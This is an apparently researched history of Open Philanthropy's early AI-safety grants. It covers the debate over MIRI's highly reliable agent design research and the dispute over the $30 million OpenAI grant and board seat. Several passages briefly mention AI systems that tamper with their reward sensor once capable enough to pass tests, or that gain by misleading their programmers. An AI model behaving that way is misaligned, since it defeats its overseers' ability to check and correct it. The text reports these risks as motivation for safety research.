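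Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount that it hoped would signal its attitude accurately, and other donors were bound to read it as a signal.

### The fundraiser and the bet

MIRI's fundraiser opened on 16 September 2016 with a basic target of $750,000. By the end of October, 251 donors had given $589,248, about $160,000 short of the target. Gifts in November and December made up the difference. Soares (2015) reported $631,957 from 263 donors in the summer 2015 drive.

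Four days before the drive ended, when MIRI had raised only about $384,000, Soares worried that donors thought Open Philanthropy would take over MIRI's funding or wanted them to hold back. Gregory Lewis, a forum user, suggested a simpler explanation, that a lukewarm review had made keen donors less enthusiastic. About $205,000 then arrived in the last four days, so many of the missing donors were just late. The final total was 7% below the previous summer's, but MIRI had also run a second drive in 2015 and didn't plan one for 2016. The figures are consistent with a mild version of Lewis's theory but are only weak evidence for it.

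Lewis and Soares argued mainly about what the review had shown. Lewis could accept that HRAD might be the wrong approach, since he thought the field should try several. He was more worried that the work wasn't very good. MIRI said reviewers needed long conversations with its staff before they could see the value of the research. Lewis found this hard to believe, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. If they couldn't understand the research, he wrote, MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

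Soares agreed that two of the papers were technically unimpressive. MIRI had finished the proof in one in less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing that the two obvious approaches to logical uncertainty conflicted, which led to logical induction. He had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he saw only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one paper good, and a 20% chance for the other. He meant that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical ability, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and they gave weight to their own advisers' reviews of the same papers.

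Lewis thought MIRI should have sent the papers that were best by academic standards. Soares answered that MIRI had produced only ten relevant papers in the period, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to review one of the stronger candidates because it didn't meet other criteria. He also blamed himself for wrongly assuming that Dewey had understood him.

Soares correctly predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed, but this doesn't show whether the research was worth funding. Reviewers would react the same way to weak papers and to good ideas they hadn't had time to absorb. Soares said it was reasonable to remain sceptical and that cautious donors should wait for clearer successes.

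Lewis had already bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

### Dewey's 10%

In July 2017 Dewey explained his view of HRAD on the forum. He gave HRAD about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. His estimate fell to about 10% once he accounted for the other research.

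He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI, which was very close to what HRAD aimed for, didn't seem to apply to real systems, though two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them. He also would have expected more AI researchers to support HRAD if it were promising. He raised an objection himself, that few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though he thought it was very good philosophy. But some philosophers had studied that work seriously and persuaded him that it was good, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who could vouch for HRAD.

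The figure halved because Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason as people do, from human demonstrations and feedback. He borrowed Christiano's argument that such a system wouldn't need to understand people perfectly. Even with a vague understanding, it could predict that its users wouldn't approve of being killed, and if it started out roughly right, it would ask them what to do and accept correction. Developers could also train it to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. If the lack of a deeper theory caused problems, Dewey expected at least some to appear in weaker systems first, while researchers could still respond, though he admitted that others might appear only in very capable systems.

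He still wanted someone to fund HRAD, because few others would pay for it and it might matter more than he thought. MIRI already seemed about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. His 10% estimate assumed that HRAD would reach maturity. If MIRI had a one in ten chance of getting it there in time, the overall chance of a significant benefit would be about 1%.

Soares replied that small early mistakes can be very hard to undo. The programming language C, designed in the early 1970s, marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later that choice was still a major source of security holes. He didn't expect most flaws in an advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. More often, he thought, the system wouldn't work, or it would be obviously misaligned and its developers wouldn't be able to fix it in a reasonable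 time.

Dewey thought the case for HRAD was mainly about unforeseen problems. Soares said that MIRI was also concerned with foreseeable ones, such as a system that gains by misleading its programmers, and that a better basic understanding should help with many of them at once. But he said there was usually no simple link between one research problem and one kind of failure. This is true of much basic science, but it meant that funders had little they could test.

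### One very good review

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years but moved sooner. In October 2017 it announced $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a single review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

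Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, about the value of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The review was a better answer to Lewis's doubts about quality than to Dewey's doubts about relevance, because an excellent theorem can still have nothing to do with the AI systems that people end up building.

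Lewis conceded the bet, wrote that he was "wiser, albeit poorer", and paid the $1,000 to MIRI, Shulman's chosen charity. He also took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought.

By 2017, money was no longer MIRI's main problem. MIRI raised about $3.16 million that year, including the first $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, and expected to spend about $1.9 million (MIRI, 2017). It told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund someone else, although it knew of no better use for their money.

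### Would advanced AI look like machine learning?

The main disagreement was over whether advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the day and, if so, whether people could align it without new theory. The two sides were closer on the first question than they seemed, because half of MIRI's researchers had started on a second agenda in 2016, for a world in which something like deep learning produced human-level AI in about 20 years. Dewey thought that people could probably align such systems by building on existing methods. MIRI thought that most approaches to advanced AI would take years of extra work to align if developers left alignment until afterwards, and that researchers had to steer the field towards designs they could understand.

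Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, later found four arguments for HRAD in the debate, which they didn't try to settle. The most modest is that HRAD teaches people something useful about AI safety. MIRI's staff mostly argued for "deconfusion", the idea that nobody can align an AI while still confused about what reasoning and agency are. A more ambitious argument is that HRAD could yield a theory precise enough to build a safe AI from scratch, and the most ambitious is that this theory could predict any AI's behaviour. Rice and Manheim read Dewey as attacking the precise theories, and found no MIRI researcher who had promised a theory that could predict any AI. This helps explain why Dewey and Soares kept misunderstanding each other. Deconfusion is easier to defend than a precise theory, but critics replied that an imprecise theory wouldn't help much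 with real systems, and that studying machine learning could also reduce confusion.

On the first question, the evidence now favours Open Philanthropy's advisers. Companies built the leading AI systems with deep learning, not HRAD's theories, and train them partly on human feedback, much as Dewey had hoped. Researchers still disagree about whether the same methods can align systems far more capable than people. MIRI thinks they can't, and still holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone uses them to build superhuman AI (MIRI 2026).

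### What became of the research

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. In 2018 MIRI said it was encouraging its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience. Ben Pace, a LessWrong user, objected that secrecy by default was a very bad strategy for outreach and building the field. The secrecy was also awkward for donors, since a published result had just persuaded MIRI's largest sceptical funder to give more.

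Two years later MIRI (2020) quoted Soares's judgement that these directions had "largely failed". Soares was writing about the work that began in 2017, not HRAD, and MIRI had continued some of its older theoretical research alongside that work. A clearer judgement of HRAD appears in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which quotes an explanation that MIRI was moving away from this kind of theory because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. The same year MIRI (2024) admitted that there had been little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, at MIRI or anywhere else.

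A donor who funded HRAD in 2016 got some admired mathematics and no known way to make an advanced AI safer. MIRI's pessimism about the time available doesn't prove that the theory was mistaken, since the work might have needed decades. But the advisers had warned in 2016 that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced advanced AI first.

MIRI now tries to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current, safe AI. In 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research but worked mostly on communications and policy (MIRI 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, roughly four times its 2016 budget. In December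 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. It asked for $6 million and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

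## Open Philanthropy's early AI grants and the OpenAI dispute

In March 2017, between its two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, its largest grant until then. Critics feared the money would help someone build dangerous AI sooner, a worse outcome than the useless research that critics of the MIRI grants worried about.

### How AI risk became a priority

Karnofsky's team had talked to MIRI since 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers were so interested in it. As Open Philanthropy recounted in an early review of AI risk, its staff first wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to the arguments about it. They interviewed three professors in early 2014, including Russell, then paused the interviews when they heard about the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which they attended. They also looked for sophisticated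 arguments that the risk wasn't worth preparing for, and found most of what they read unconvincing. They still had doubts. For example, narrow AI systems might transform the world before general ones existed. Progress might also be slow, as it had been in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone.

Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and made it a major one the next year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he then put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but much more confident that the chance was at least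 1%.

His main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early, because he expected AI to change so much before it became transformative that present research would be irrelevant. That worried him less once he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were real problems to work on. For instance, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and it might do so only once it was very capable and had passed all its tests.

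Karnofsky admitted that the decision was debatable. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an echo chamber, so he asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside his circle and spoke with 25. They were less sceptical than he expected, though a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. He also thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. For example, he warned that institutions might race to deploy powerful AI and take too few precautions. This was the main objection to the OpenAI grant less than a year later.

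### The smaller grants

Open Philanthropy's first large AI grant went to a research competition that the Future of Life Institute was running with Musk's money. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the competition had nearly 300 applicants, and the $6 million available wouldn't pay for all the good proposals. Musk also required the institute to spend his money evenly over three years, so some of it would go unused if any projects were shorter. Open Philanthropy's contribution helped with both problems, and the competition funded 37 projects.

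Working with the institute was sometimes awkward because it was judging proposals with Open Philanthropy while also asking it for money. Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from the institute's estimate. GiveWell disclosed friendships between its staff and the applicants. Soares, for example, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, Ben Hoffman and Helen Toner. Hoffman later became a leading critic of the OpenAI grant, and Toner joined OpenAI's board.

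| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More projects in its research competition |
| 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | General support |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | about $5.5 million | Launch of Russell's research centre |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support for one year |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support for three years, with a board seat |
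| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | General support for three years |

Open Philanthropy had reservations about the second Future of Life Institute grant too. It admired the institute's conference but doubted that its news service would improve press coverage, or that its campaign against investment in nuclear weapons would change policy. Open Philanthropy also supported AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about advanced AI, and renewed that support with $100,000 over two years. By October 2016 it had given about $7.5 million to reduce AI risk, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), or about a quarter of the size of the OpenAI grant.

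### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it replied by proposing a partnership. OpenAI would get $10 million a year, and Karnofsky would join its board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

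Open Philanthropy thought very few organisations were explicitly trying to build transformative AI and had the researchers to do it. It named OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London. By working closely with one of them, it hoped to get more safety research done there and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. If transformative AI came within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than any group working only on reducing risk. It also liked that OpenAI had other funders, because it was wary of supplying too much of any organisation's budget.

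Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It thought wide distribution might reduce AI risk, but might increase it if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it saw no clear disagreement, though it expected that other disagreements might arise.

Dario Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but it had also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories. It didn't publish a list of risks and reservations for the OpenAI grant, though it had done so for the much smaller grant in 2015. It also didn't discuss whether its money might bring dangerous AI sooner.

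### Hoffman's criticism

Hoffman had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for a year. In April 2017 he published two posts about the grant on his own blog and on LessWrong. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* first supposed that OpenAI's research was a step towards superintelligence. In that case, he argued, a second strong laboratory would put pressure on DeepMind. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one with a close rival may skip the checks for fear that the rival will finish first. The rival sees this and hurries as well. This would be most dangerous if AI could improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. OpenAI also published its results, which could help other competitors who cared less about safety.

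Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to draw money, talented people and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI that were working on the harder problem. He thought OpenAI's ordinary AI research was probably good for the world and objected mainly to calling it safety work.

Some people thought $30 million was a cheap price for the board seat, because it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's funders had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, replied that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval. He worried that people deciding a year later where to give or work would see the grant as an endorsement. If the other safety groups that Open Philanthropy funded didn't criticise OpenAI,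 those people would think everyone agreed. So either the money significantly expanded a laboratory that Hoffman thought was increasing the risk, or it didn't, and Open Philanthropy had obtained the seat by putting its reputation behind OpenAI.

### The replies on his blog

Christiano, speaking for himself, agreed that OpenAI wasn't yet investing much in alignment, but he thought Hoffman had greatly exaggerated the effect of one more laboratory on competition. He wrote that each new group usually makes coordination harder, but that a group with good enough intentions could make it easier. He asked Hoffman to imagine being Musk and believing that Google and DeepMind would probably act destructively. He then asked whether Hoffman would really leave AI to them because another competitor is bad, all else equal. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed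 than its rivals to making AI go well.

He also thought openness mattered little, because a monopoly on AI had never been likely and he expected future competitors to depend more on hardware and researchers than on access to results from 2017. Other commenters pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had done far more to start a race by spurring investment in Asia.

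These were good objections to the idea of a race between two laboratories, but they don't show that OpenAI made no difference. In June a commenter returned to cite a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, on training AI systems from human preferences, as evidence of cooperation. Companies later used this kind of training in their leading models, so the work counts as both safety research and progress towards more useful AI.

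Another commenter, Sarah Constantin, wrote, "From the outside, this looks like nepotism," since the money was going to the employer of two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates. She asked why the largest grant hadn't gone to someone like Russell, although his centre had received $5.5 million the year before. Her stronger point was that outsiders can check a funder's reasons when it gives money to the best charity it can find, but can't easily check the value of influence it uses in private.

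A friend of Amodei's replied that most of the other leading laboratories belonged to companies or governments and couldn't accept donations. She also thought a grant should do as much good as possible, not reward the winner of a fair competition. Hoffman mostly accepted this and said the personal ties wouldn't have bothered him much on their own. He was more worried by a strategy of giving "lots of money to whoever has the most, in order to influence them."

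### What the forum argued about

Most of this argument took place on Hoffman's blog. On the EA Forum, a user compared the OpenAI grant with Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. All four advisers on that review had a background in machine learning or favoured it as an approach to alignment, so likely critics had reviewed MIRI's work. OpenAI didn't seem to have faced similar scrutiny, and two of the four advisers worked there. Someone who was sceptical of deep learning but liked the grant replied that Christiano knew MIRI's work as well as anyone outside MIRI. They agreed, however, that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant made Open Philanthropy look bad.

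The forum also has a copy of Hoffman's longer essay *Effective altruism is self-recommending*. In it, he argued that GiveWell had begun by finding good charities, and that Open Philanthropy had moved on to shaping new programmes and was now buying control of an organisation without any specific plan. He wrote that each step required more trust, but that nobody had checked whether the earlier grants had achieved what the funder predicted.

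In 2018 a philosopher of science made a similar complaint on the forum about the second MIRI grant, and asked why Open Philanthropy had relied on one anonymous reviewer instead of a panel of experts. A defender cited Open Philanthropy's policy of "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures in the hope of a few enormous successes. On this view, ideas with that potential often look weak to most people, and the reasons for backing them can be hard to write down. The philosopher answered that this described Open Philanthropy's approach but gave outsiders no way to judge how well it worked. Karnofsky had drawn the same contrast at an Open Philanthropy event in May 2017, when he said GiveWell was for donors who wanted a case that someone could demonstrate and write up.

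Large grants also left small donors wondering what to do. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, a forum post, argued that the big funders probably had more money for the field than its existing organisations could use. Shulman had been more hopeful at the end of 2016, arguing on the forum that small donors willing to take risks should plan to do at least as well with an extra dollar as the very largest ones. In *GiveWell*, a post on his blog, Hoffman considered whether a large funder should leave the easily explained charities to everyone else, and pointed out that this makes sense only if the funder knows something useful that it can't efficiently share. The board seat was an unusual case, because a small donor couldn't have bought one even with the same information.

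### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

OpenAI was already 15 months old when it received Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant can't have created it. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, returned to the subject in a later forum discussion after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have set up its for-profit business and raised money from investors before 2019, or its first funders would have given more. He hoped the partnership had slowed AI progress and doubted that it had sped it up. One user replied that critics thought OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms without the grant, not that it would never have existed.

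Another user compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough, and another $30 million raises that chance to 73%. If the laboratory already has $1 billion, the extra money makes almost no difference. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors fund it because they liked its story and some smaller results. He thought OpenAI could have raised another $30 million without a breakthrough, and pointed out that its founders had promised up to $1 billion.

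However, pledged funding is not the same as available cash. In a later LessWrong discussion, a critic cited a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses that year. That puts its total expenses at about $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of its budget, far more than the 3% people mentioned in 2017. The grant may well have mattered to OpenAI at the time, but it probably didn't speed up AI much, because other funders were available.

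The people who went to work at OpenAI may have mattered more than the money. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked the forum what would have happened without this kind of support. Ryan Greenblatt answered that effective altruists and others with similar motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer by roughly six months to three years, and that the money had a tiny effect by comparison. He didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. But if even a few were, Hoffman's worry about approval was more serious than his worry about money.

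### Did the board seat buy influence?

Greenblatt still thought this was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made. He wrote that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment in exchange for speeding up the race by 0.001% would be an amazingly good trade, though he thought the actual speed-up was much larger. Nick Laing, who had raised the 0.001% figure, said he would instinctively reject the same trade at 0.1% but was very unsure, and neither of them had a way to measure the 5% increase in focus.

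Another user thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment. Will Aldred later pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. He said the computing power used in training multiplied by 4.2 each year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the total in 2027.

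Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which a user quoted in the same thread. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place, and that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been valuable. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was hard to prove what difference any board member makes. Another user remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes that she wasn't allowed to describe.

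Moskovitz also said that Sam Altman hadn't been using the seat to get a deal done. He remembered Altman's attitude as "hey would you like to join in on this?" and thought that new organisations normally gave seats to their major backers. If so, Hoffman was probably wrong to think OpenAI gave up the seat only in return for approval, though OpenAI may have got the approval anyway.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a rival AI company. Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and other members fired Altman. According to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, Toner said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Altman returned within days, and Toner and another member, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

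On the forum's *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread*, one user complained that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without enough reason to trust him. In the later LessWrong discussion, the critic of the grant cited the board's failure to remove him as evidence that the seat had achieved little. Someone replied that betting markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out, so a reasonable person in 2017 couldn't have known that the board would lose. This is a fair defence of the original decision, but the board's power to overrule Altman was one of the main reasons the seat could have been valuable, and that power failed the first time the board used it.
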